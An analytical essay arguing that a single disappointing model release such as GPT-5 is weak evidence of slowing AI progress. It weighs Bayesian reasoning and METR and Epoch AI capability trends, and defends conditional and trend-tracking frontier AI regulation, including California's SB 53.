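# Conditional and Trend-Tracking AI Regulation as a Reply to Arguments from Single Model Releases

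## The GPT-5 launch, the argument against regulation and three replies

Conditional AI regulation places duties on a developer only when its AI system, or the computing power used to build it, passes a stated threshold. Trend-tracking regulation ties duties to the measured pace of AI progress, so that they tighten or loosen as the pace changes. Supporters of both have to answer an objection that often returns when a heavily promoted model disappoints, which is that AI progress is slowing, so laws against catastrophic AI risk guard against something that won't happen, or won't happen soon. One well-known occasion was the American company OpenAI's release of GPT-5, the new model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 7 August 2025.

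The laws in dispute apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Because a statute needs a more precise definition, legislators usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^26. Some of these laws require only transparency. They make developers publish safety plans, report incidents or protect whistleblowers, but let them release a model without anyone's approval. California's SB 53 is one such law, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) places it in a regulatory tradition that goes back to the nuclear industry's safety committees and reporting duties. In August 2025, SB 53 was still a bill, and Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reported that a trade group was urging the state's governor to oppose it.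 The talk of a stall in AI therefore came before the bill's fate was decided.

A language model acquires its abilities in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. During reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, it receives rewards for good answers and completed tasks. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport compares pretraining to building a car and the later work to souping it up. He likens GPT-3 to a sedan and GPT-4 to a sports car, and says the industry turned to tuning existing models when building bigger ones stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a defined scoring method.

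### The launch and its reception

OpenAI had raised expectations very high. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI (Fortune, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do whatever people can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* promised "a significant leap in intelligence". The name raised hopes further, because earlier whole-number steps in the series had meant a much larger model. GPT-5 was a refinement, and Transformer argued that under OpenAI's earlier naming practice it would have been called something like GPT-4.5.

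Much of what went wrong in the first days after the launch had little to do with the model's ability. GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. The router broke on launch day, which Altman admitted had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). OpenAI also withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without notice. Some users lost a working routine and others a chatbot personality they had grown fond of, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and Altman conceded that the sudden withdrawal was a mistake. Willison noted that the older GPT-4o was back for all paying customers by 12 August.

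The press treated the launch as news about AI technology as well as about GPT-5. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains pointed to slowing progress, the New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether it was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects these reactions to dispute them. On 9 August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong and that vigorous competition among similar models had produced a "Goldilocks" situation, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported.

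### The argument from the launch

The case against regulation circulated mostly in pieces. Assembled, it has five steps:

1. GPT-5 was a fair test of the frontier. The best-known AI company released it more than two years after GPT-4, with rivals close behind and every commercial reason to show the best it had.
2. It disappointed, improving only a little on models that customers could already use.
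3. So progress at the frontier has slowed.
4. So the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe are distant.
5. So rules aimed at those capabilities are unnecessary, at least for now.

In this form, the argument does not depend on the broken router. A defender can discount every launch-week fault and rest step 2 on benchmarks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, GPT-5 came second to xAI's Grok 4 on tests of abstract pattern recognition and did not improve on OpenAI's own o3 on several coding tests. Step 3 need not rest on one model either. The Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a mechanism: AI companies had used up the free training data on the internet, and limits on chips and energy were constraining further growth. If that is right, a weak release is roughly what one would expect. Step 5 gets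 some support from the general worry that a law written before a danger has taken shape may regulate the wrong thing while costing developers money from its first day.

Different people supported different steps of the argument. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, stated the first most plainly. He told Heikkilä and colleagues that GPT-5 was the "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and that the attempt had not worked. The second step had support well beyond the sceptics. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published in Transformer the day after the launch, came from a writer who had at first called the release "surprisingly incremental" and later thought that reaction too hasty.

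Claims about the third step varied in strength. François Fleuret of Meta saw a plateau, and Marcus saw diminishing returns. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, said returns were diminishing only for models trained purely on text, and denied that deep learning as a whole was near a ceiling. Altman told reporters that chatbots like ChatGPT were not going to get much better, but that the underlying models were still improving quickly. The Edinburgh academic Michael Rovatsos, writing in The Conversation (2025), was more tentative, suggesting that GPT-5 might mark a shift away from ever more complicated models, which could make room for AI that engineers can control. A person can hold any of these views about the technology without having a view on safety laws.

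Officials enter the argument at step 4. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was now "effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*). The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik (2025) wrote in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* that the perception of AI as a coming threat to humanity had ended abruptly on launch day.

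Sacks agrees with them on the conclusion but argues for it differently. His post, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), grants "strong improvement" across the leading companies. Sacks denies that there is a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind. He reasons that if this were happening, companies could not keep overtaking one another, as they do now. His argument would hold even if GPT-5 had been a triumph, provided that rivals soon matched it, and Cowen was himself "quite pleased" with the model. So evidence that GPT-5 was a good model, or that it fitted the existing trend, does not answer Sacks. A stronger objection is that several companies can reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, and a legislator can infer little from a close race about how fast all of them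 are moving. Sacks also allowed that the situation could change.

The fifth step is harder to attribute explicitly to anyone. Sacks's post says nothing explicit about safety laws, though it does warn that government could turn "Trust & Safety" work into censorship. Krishnan came closer with the word "harmful", since a harmful idea is presumably one that has led to bad policy. Garrison Lovely's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes accelerationists who fear that overregulation will smother the industry and who saw the disappointment as a new chance to change how the country approaches AI safety. The policy conclusion seems to have been more a mood in Washington than a worked-out argument, so replies to it are partly replies to a reconstruction.

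Many people who found GPT-5 disappointing, or doubted AGI altogether, still wanted more regulation. Lovely notes that researchers identified with "AI ethics" have long thought the pace of progress overstated but favour rules because they are concerned about harms AI already causes. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that shares this outlook, complains that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while present systems affect their citizens. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* draws the opposite conclusion to step 5 from the same botched launch. It asks Congress to treat AI hype like any other claim that can move markets, and adds that if the sceptics are wrong about AGI, a company that cannot manage a product launch is a poor custodian for it. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell likened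 the moment to the start of the 1980s "AI winter", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, yet he remains one of the best-known advocates of AI safety and told Lovely that the case for it "isn't about imminence".

### Three replies

The first reply is that policy should follow measured trends rather than a single launch. It is an objection to premise 1 and to the inference from premises 1 and 2 to the slowdown in premise 3. *GPT-5 is no slowdown* made this reply within a day of the launch. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model at OpenAI, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had multiplied pretraining compute about a hundredfold and that GPT-5 had not, so the release did not test what another such increase would bring. The same article cites the head of the evaluation group METR, who placed GPT-5 slightly above the existing trend in the length of tasks that models can complete.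 Because the reply depends on the measurements, anyone who tells legislators to follow the trend must also accept the implications for policy if the trend flattens.

The second reply is that rules can be written to apply only if dangerous capabilities arrive. On this view, premise 5 does not follow even if the slowdown is real. A capability trigger brings duties into force when a model passes a test for a stated ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A compute threshold does so when training passes a stated number of operations. If progress stalls below the trigger or threshold, the duties do not take effect, so a sceptic who is confident of the stall should expect the rule to impose little burden.

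The third reply also disputes the step to premise 5, but it does so by arguing that a slowdown makes transparency rules less burdensome. The rules apply whether or not anything dangerous appears, but the reply holds that publishing a safety plan is a small burden if AI improves much more slowly than recent trends suggest, because there is then little to report. The legal research group LawAI takes a position close to the second and third replies under the name "radical optionality". It argues that some policies add meaningfully to safety with little harm to innovation, and that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while they quickly build the institutions, channels of information and legal powers they may need later.

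Someone can make all three replies at once without contradiction. The first won't persuade a reader who, like Marcus, has independent reasons to think that scaling is failing, but the other two don't require that reader to change their view of the technology.

None of the three replies directly challenges the inference from slower progress to distant danger. That inference is weaker than it looks, because progress can be slower than forecast without the danger being far off. In April 2025, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner pointed out that a "short" timeline to advanced AI used to mean decades and that even one decade now counts as "long", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*. She told Lovely that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for many people to be working on the problem. On that view, there would still be good reason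 to prepare even if the expected date slipped by several years.

### Cause or talking point

The launch's effect on policy is uncertain. Heikkilä and colleagues reported that suspicions of a slowdown were already influencing American trade and technology policy, and connected this with President Trump's willingness to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips to China. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, found that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure.

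The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that this gets the order of events wrong. He says the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips and models for months, and that GPT-5 was only the "latest talking point" for officials who had already chosen their course. The dates mostly support him. According to Axios, the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before the launch. Dean Ball, a White House adviser until that August, recounts in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that he was in the audience in July when Trump called for a federal framework to override state AI regulation. The H20 decision also appears to predate the disappointment, because Transformer was already reporting on 8 August that a backlog of licence applications had delayed shipments of the chips.

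However, Mowshowitz also warns in the same essay that a false impression of failure could fool the government into ignoring the possibility of AGI. This would matter most with officials and legislators who had not yet made up their minds. If he is right about the rest, refuting the argument from the launch would have changed little inside the White House in 2025. That does not affect whether the argument is sound, and legislators elsewhere, such as in Sacramento, still had to judge it.

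The administration's course also changed. Shakeel Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that by June 2026 Trump had signed an executive order on AI with a 30-day review period, which Ball described as a significant loss for the Sacks wing. Krishnan, who was leaving his post, still ruled out formal licensing that July. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* reported him saying there would be no "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States.

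## What one model release can show about the pace of AI progress

Bayes' theorem is the standard way to weigh a disappointing GPT-5 launch as evidence that frontier progress has slowed. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a disappointing launch if progress has slowed, divided by its probability if progress continues at its earlier pace. The odds of a slowdown after the launch equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If a disappointing launch is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the launch should not change anyone's estimate of the odds, however poor the model.

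Suppose that before the launch a legislator puts the chance of a slowdown at 25% (odds of 1 to 3), and that a slowdown would make a disappointing flagship model 80% likely. Both figures are invented for illustration. How much a disappointing model should change the legislator's estimate then depends on how often flagship models disappoint while progress is steady.

| Chance of a disappointing launch under steady progress | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a slowdown, after the launch |
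|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 73% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 35% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 28% |

Two people can agree that GPT-5 was a let-down, and that a slowdown would explain it well, yet still put the probability of a slowdown at 73% and 28% respectively. Much of the commentary in August 2025 pointed out how well the launch fitted a slowdown, which concerns only the 80% chance of a let-down if progress had slowed. The chance of a let-down without a slowdown, shown in the left-hand column, matters more, and several facts about GPT-5 raise it.

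How much a launch shows also depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, judged the model a solid step on the existing trend but said it made arguments for an exponential take-off harder to sustain. That seems right. If AI had already been improving itself at great speed in 2025, an incremental flagship model would have been very surprising, perhaps 5% likely. Such a launch was ten times likelier under steady progress, so it is good evidence against a take-off. Sacks's post also drew that conclusion, and the launch supports him on that point.

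### Why GPT-5 was weak evidence of a slowdown

OpenAI skipped the usual hundredfold increase in pretraining compute for GPT-5 and probably used less training compute in total than it had for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. That estimate comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI describes a developer who, until late 2024, might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the later stages. New reinforcement learning methods then made the later stages so much more effective that the developer could get the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Under pressure from rivals, OpenAI focused on this cheaper approach with a smaller model.

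OpenAI could hardly have spared the chips that summer to train a true successor on the old pattern, which would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 AI chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and would probably tie up around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

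A sceptic can fairly answer that this is itself a reason to expect slower progress. Releasing a hundredfold larger model every two years would, as You also calculated, require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year. He called that unrealistic and considered a three-year interval more feasible. So the leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 probably couldn't have continued at the same pace. But that conclusion rests on estimates of computing capacity, so anyone could have reached it a month before GPT-5's launch, and the model's quality adds very little to it.

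People also compared GPT-5 with newer models than they had compared GPT-4 with in 2023. When GPT-4 appeared, GPT-3 was almost three years old and there was little else on the market. GPT-5 had rivals released within the previous few months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. When the lead changes this often, a new model will usually beat its rivals by only a little, even if the whole field is improving fast. The forecaster Peter Wildeford found GPT-5 roughly level with Google's and xAI's models on a set of difficult science questions. He found it ahead on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only by as much as the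 trend would predict.

OpenAI's own earlier releases had used up most of the distance from GPT-4. Obsolete suggests that the company could have given the name GPT-5 to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, which became o3, and that the name would have seemed better deserved. The scores that Epoch AI publishes make the same point:

- GPT-4 (March 2023): 125.8
- o1 (December 2024): 142.3
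- o3 (April 2025): 146.8
- GPT-5 (August 2025): 150.0

By April 2025, o3 had covered about 87% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The remaining 3.2 points took less than four months, a rate of about 10 points a year, which matches the average between GPT-4 and o3. GPT-5 looks like a sharp slowdown if the baseline is instead the year before o3, when OpenAI's best score rose by more than 19 points. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because Epoch's uncertainty range for o3 runs from 143.9 to 148.9. GPT-5's gain over o3 could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points, and the annual rate anywhere from 4 to 20, a range that includes both baselines.

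### Tests near their ceiling

New Scientist reported, based on old benchmarks, that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter, Alex Wilkins, named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

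Models already score so close to the maximum on these tests that further improvement barely registers, a problem called saturation. GPT-4 scored 14 points below the maximum on MMLU, so no successor could have repeated its 42-point rise. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed two-thirds fewer problems than GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed four-fifths fewer than GPT-4. The second step is therefore the larger one if we count failures instead of percentage points. There is no neutral way to choose between the two measures. Epoch AI, which used percentage points to compare GPT generations, concedes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

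Scores on harder tests rose a great deal. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real coding problems, GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Obsolete compares GPT-4o's 9.3% in May 2024 with OpenAI's figure of nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version of GPT-5.

However, the choice of benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. Epoch looked for benchmarks that AI researchers cited widely in each period and on which the earlier model did poorly. A test on which the earlier model scores almost nothing leaves room for a large gain, which a nearly saturated test would rule out. Epoch chose benchmarks the same way for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so its finding that both were large is reasonable, but the method can't rank them precisely. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete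 has no fixed maximum, and it shows a 36-fold improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Higher benchmark scores may not correspond to anything users would notice. Although Obsolete argues against a slowdown, it cites METR experiments in which AI-written code passed automated tests but still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it. Newport thought GPT-5 was marginally better than its predecessors for some purposes and worse for others. That fits the experience of a customer who had been using o3 in July, but is harder to believe of someone who had last used GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, when it could not search the web or run code. The benchmark gains probably overstate the practical change, but progress has stalled since GPT-4 only if almost all of those gains are illusory.

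### Models the public can't buy

Companies do not always release their best models. Mowshowitz wrote in August 2025 that OpenAI by all reports had better models internally, if one ignored their cost and lack of polish. In the same essay, he quoted Altman as saying that the company could have made another giant model but lacked the chips to offer it to everyone who would want it.

Anyone who judged Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by what it was selling in spring 2026 would have underestimated its most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that when the company released Opus 4.7 in April, it admitted that the model trailed Mythos, which it was not offering to the public. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 a month later. In its system card, the report on testing that accompanies a model, Anthropic (2026) called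 Opus 4.8 its most capable model for general access but said that it was still weaker overall than Mythos Preview.

The lag between internal and public models is a weaker defence of steady progress than its supporters sometimes suggest. If public models always trail internal ones by six months, the public record shows the right pace, six months late. The record misleads about pace only when the lag changes, for instance because a company starts holding back its strongest models for safety or because it can't afford to run them. Such changes happened in 2026. The evidence for one in August 2025 is thinner, and it would be unwise to assume that OpenAI had a much better unreleased model then.

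### When a theory stakes itself on one release

The reasons above all make a disappointing launch more probable under steady progress. But such a launch is strong evidence against a theory that confidently predicted a triumph. Suppose an account of steady AI progress gives a disappointing GPT-5 only a 5% chance. If the chance under a slowdown is still 80%, the likelihood ratio is 16, and a legislator who began with a 25% probability of a slowdown should end at about 84%. In science, too, one observation can be decisive when a theory has confidently predicted a different result.

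Marcus argues from a single release in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. He describes the idea that scaling alone might produce AGI as a hypothesis that has received about half a trillion dollars and unusual patience, and he thinks GPT-5's performance should lead people to abandon it. OpenAI raised expectations at the launch, where Altman compared using GPT-5 to talking to a "legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Marcus had recorded his own expectations before the release, so they deserve more credit than a judgment made afterwards.

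A prediction helps decide between two hypotheses only if it would have failed under one of them. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, Marcus forecast that GPT-5 would be the shiniest model yet but still not a critical step towards AI that people can trust. He disclosed at the end that almost every word came from an essay he had written about GPT-4 in December 2022, with the name changed. He thought the forecast had been correct for GPT-4 too, yet he also says that GPT-4 was widely seen as a radical advance on GPT-3. A forecast that came true for both models may be right about the limits of the technology, but it can't help distinguish fast progress from slow progress.

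The larger difficulty is that scaling theory predicts the results of a big increase in compute, which a new version number does not imply. OpenAI did not make that increase for GPT-5, so the model's performance could not refute the theory. Altman's promises did fail, which is a good reason to discount his next ones.

Marcus could reply that OpenAI chose not to scale up perhaps because scaling had stopped working, which would make the missing hundredfold increase evidence for the sceptics. This reply has some force, and it makes GPT-4.5 relevant, since Epoch thinks that model was probably an earlier attempt at the one OpenAI meant to call GPT-5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the team had been "aiming for another 10x jump" (quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*). GPT-4.5 was therefore a much fairer test of scaling than GPT-5, even though a tenfold increase is only half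 of a hundredfold step on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for compute.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people as a product, and You believes that OpenAI saw it as a disaster that the big model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. It did better as a test of whether extra pretraining still yields the expected benefit. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used eight language models that Meta released over eight months in 2024, the largest about 400 times the size of the smallest, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. When this trend was extended from GPT-4, GPT-4.5 landed on or above the line. The comparison may make GPT-4.5 look slightly better than it was, because the line is based on compute alone and OpenAI also had two further years of research to draw on. A model that only just reached the line would have gained nothing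 from that research.

On balance, GPT-4.5 supports the claim that larger pretraining runs still worked but had become a poor way to spend money while reinforcement learning offered the same gains for much less. This claim is narrower than the one circulating in August 2025, and it is compatible with fast progress for as long as reinforcement learning keeps delivering those gains. Epoch warned in September 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

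Marcus doesn't rely on GPT-5 alone. He also speaks of dozens of attempts, by several companies, that ran into the same problems with reasoning and reliability. Weak evidence can accumulate. If four launches were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, together they would raise the legislator's probability from 25% to 69%. But the launches weren't fully independent, because the companies buy similar chips and copy one another's methods, so a shared shortage could make them all disappoint at once. The calculation also has to include impressive launches as well as disappointing ones.

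### The same standard for impressive launches

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. Many observers concluded that China had caught up. Mowshowitz thinks they overreacted because a story that the model had cost only $6 million misled them, the app was attractive and showed the model's reasoning, and the timing was ideal. He sees these reasons as almost the reverse of those that later hurt GPT-5.

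R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. R1 therefore did not advance the frontier and was almost no evidence about how fast the frontier was moving. It was better evidence about the gap between American and Chinese companies, because a model this strong would have been very unlikely if that gap were several years. The month between the two releases may understate the gap, since OpenAI had already announced o1's successor.

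Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case because it did go beyond earlier models. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) fitted separate straight lines to its models' scores in an earlier and a later period, using an in-house version of Epoch's index. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the periods. The highest figure came from starting the later period at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, so a single new model determined it. Anthropic noted that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, and that the company did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

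Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos. It calculated that Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line through its earlier frontier models, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was roughly four weeks ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview roughly five months. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz inferred that Mythos was ahead because it was larger. If so, the jump was mostly a one-time gain from moving to a bigger model.

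Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that nothing unusual had happened. It was not Anthropic's best model, and it was released too soon to benefit much from any help Mythos might give the company's researchers. Treating it as proof would repeat the mistake people made with GPT-5. The next frontier model is better evidence. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5's capabilities in automating AI research were "on the expected trendline of improvement". This is evidence against a continuing acceleration, but its strength depends on whether the company's expectations already accounted for the earlier jump.

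A model needs to succeed only once to show that a capability exists. A single failure is less conclusive, because another model may have the capability, or the same one may succeed with better tools. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing working attacks. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* judged some of the evidence on its cyber abilities equally consistent with a model exactly on trend and one several months ahead. It also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. A legislator concerned about cyberattacks has reason to act on that result even if Mythos Preview was exactly on trend.

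## Measured capability trends and how far they can be trusted

Judging whether a model is "on trend" requires a measured trend. Policy debates mostly rely on two measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index. Each reduces a large set of test results to one number per model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is a length of task, counted in the time that skilled people need to do it. At that length, the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

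1. METR assembles tasks with a clear test of success, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it lacks a reliable timing, it often uses an expert's estimate.
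3. It gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. In the original study it ran each model about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. It fits a curve to the results: P(success) = logistic(a × (log h − log t)). Here t is the human time for a task, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The fit finds h and a, where a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
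5. The horizon is h. For a task of exactly that length the bracket equals zero, and logistic(0) is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a professional about 4.9 hours. The same curve gives it an 80% chance on tasks of about 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. Extending the curve through those two points gives about a 37% chance on a ten-hour task. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer.

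A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take METR's human contractors about five hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working alone. It also doesn't equal five hours of an employee's work, because the contractors start each task without knowing the project. *General capability*, Gregory Lewis's (2026) critique of how people measure AI, reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors at tasks taken from maintaining METR's code.

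### How Epoch AI's index works

Epoch AI does not need to time anyone. It combines scores on about 50 existing benchmarks for about 200 models, using a formula that Lewis reproduces:

score = logistic(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability rises. On a benchmark with a = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Epoch AI doesn't know C, D or a beforehand, so it searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, but the tests overlap enough to link models that were never tested on the same one.

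The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the present one, so saying that one model scores 10% higher than another is meaningless. METR's curve has almost the same form, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. However, METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores of the models it ranks.

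### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

A doubling time is the number of months that passed divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. On METR's original suite, GPT-3 had a time horizon of about 9 seconds, GPT-4 about 5 minutes, and GPT-5 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Step | Growth | Months | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33-fold | 34 | 5.1 | 6.7 months |
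| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 27-fold | 29 | 4.8 | 6.1 months |

The step to GPT-5 was smaller, but it took five months less, so the horizon did not grow more slowly. Using METR's unrounded figure of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, the gains are the 36-fold and 25-fold mentioned earlier, and the doubling times are 6.6 and 6.2 months.

These estimates are too uncertain to show that growth sped up. METR's 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Combining the ends that imply the slowest growth gives a doubling time of almost 11 months for the second step, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and combining those that imply the fastest gives just over four. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-4 fell to 3.5 minutes and its estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214, a 61-fold gain with a doubling time of 4.9 months. METR did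 not run GPT-3 on the new tasks, so the new suite cannot be used to compare this step with the earlier one.

Doublings may also differ in how hard they are to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

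This result supports the sceptics when applied to the GPT series. About 2.6 of the 4.8 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in the easy stretch, compared with 1.3 of the 5.1 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the easy doublings were not counted as progress, each remaining doubling would have taken about 9 months before GPT-4 and 13 months after it, which would be a slowdown. This calculation overstates the slowdown, because difficulty does rise a little over the easy stretch. Even so, the 2025 comparison is weaker support for steady progress than the two doubling times suggest.

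### Testing the trend on later models

Later models are a better test, because their horizons lie beyond the easy stretch and nobody could have fitted the trend to them. Two growth rates were already public in August 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Two weeks after the GPT-5 launch, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days, or a little over four months.

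The table starts from GPT-5's 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours) and multiplies it by 2^(m/d), where m is months since GPT-5 and d is the doubling time in months. All the figures come from Time Horizon 1.1. Metavert read the estimates for the later models from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Months after GPT-5 | Predicted, 7-month doubling | Predicted, 4-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
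|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 h | 6.5 h | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.3 h | 7.1 h | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 6.5 h | 10.1 h | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 6.8 h | 11.0 h | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 7.1 h | 12.0 h | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 | 7.9 h | 14.3 h | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) |

At the end of 2025, the seven-month rate looked right. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview then exceeded even the four-month prediction. METR cautiously reported the Mythos result as at least 16 hours, still above the predicted 14.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 fell short of both predictions, but the trend concerns the best model at each date, and neither was the best. However, picking the highest of several noisy estimates biases the result upwards, so part of Opus 4.6's lead may be luck.

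The four-month rate fits better, but the test can't rule out the seven-month rate. The interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 117 to 480 minutes. If the true horizon was at the top of that range, doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of nearly 18 hours by April 2026. The GPT-5 estimate also predates a March 2026 correction to METR's method, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to about 293. A similar correction for GPT-5 would lower every prediction by about 8% and barely change the comparison.

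The measurements fit poorly with a stall in progress after GPT-5. In that case, the best horizon in April 2026 would still have been about 3.6 hours, but the entire interval for Mythos Preview lies above the interval for GPT-5.

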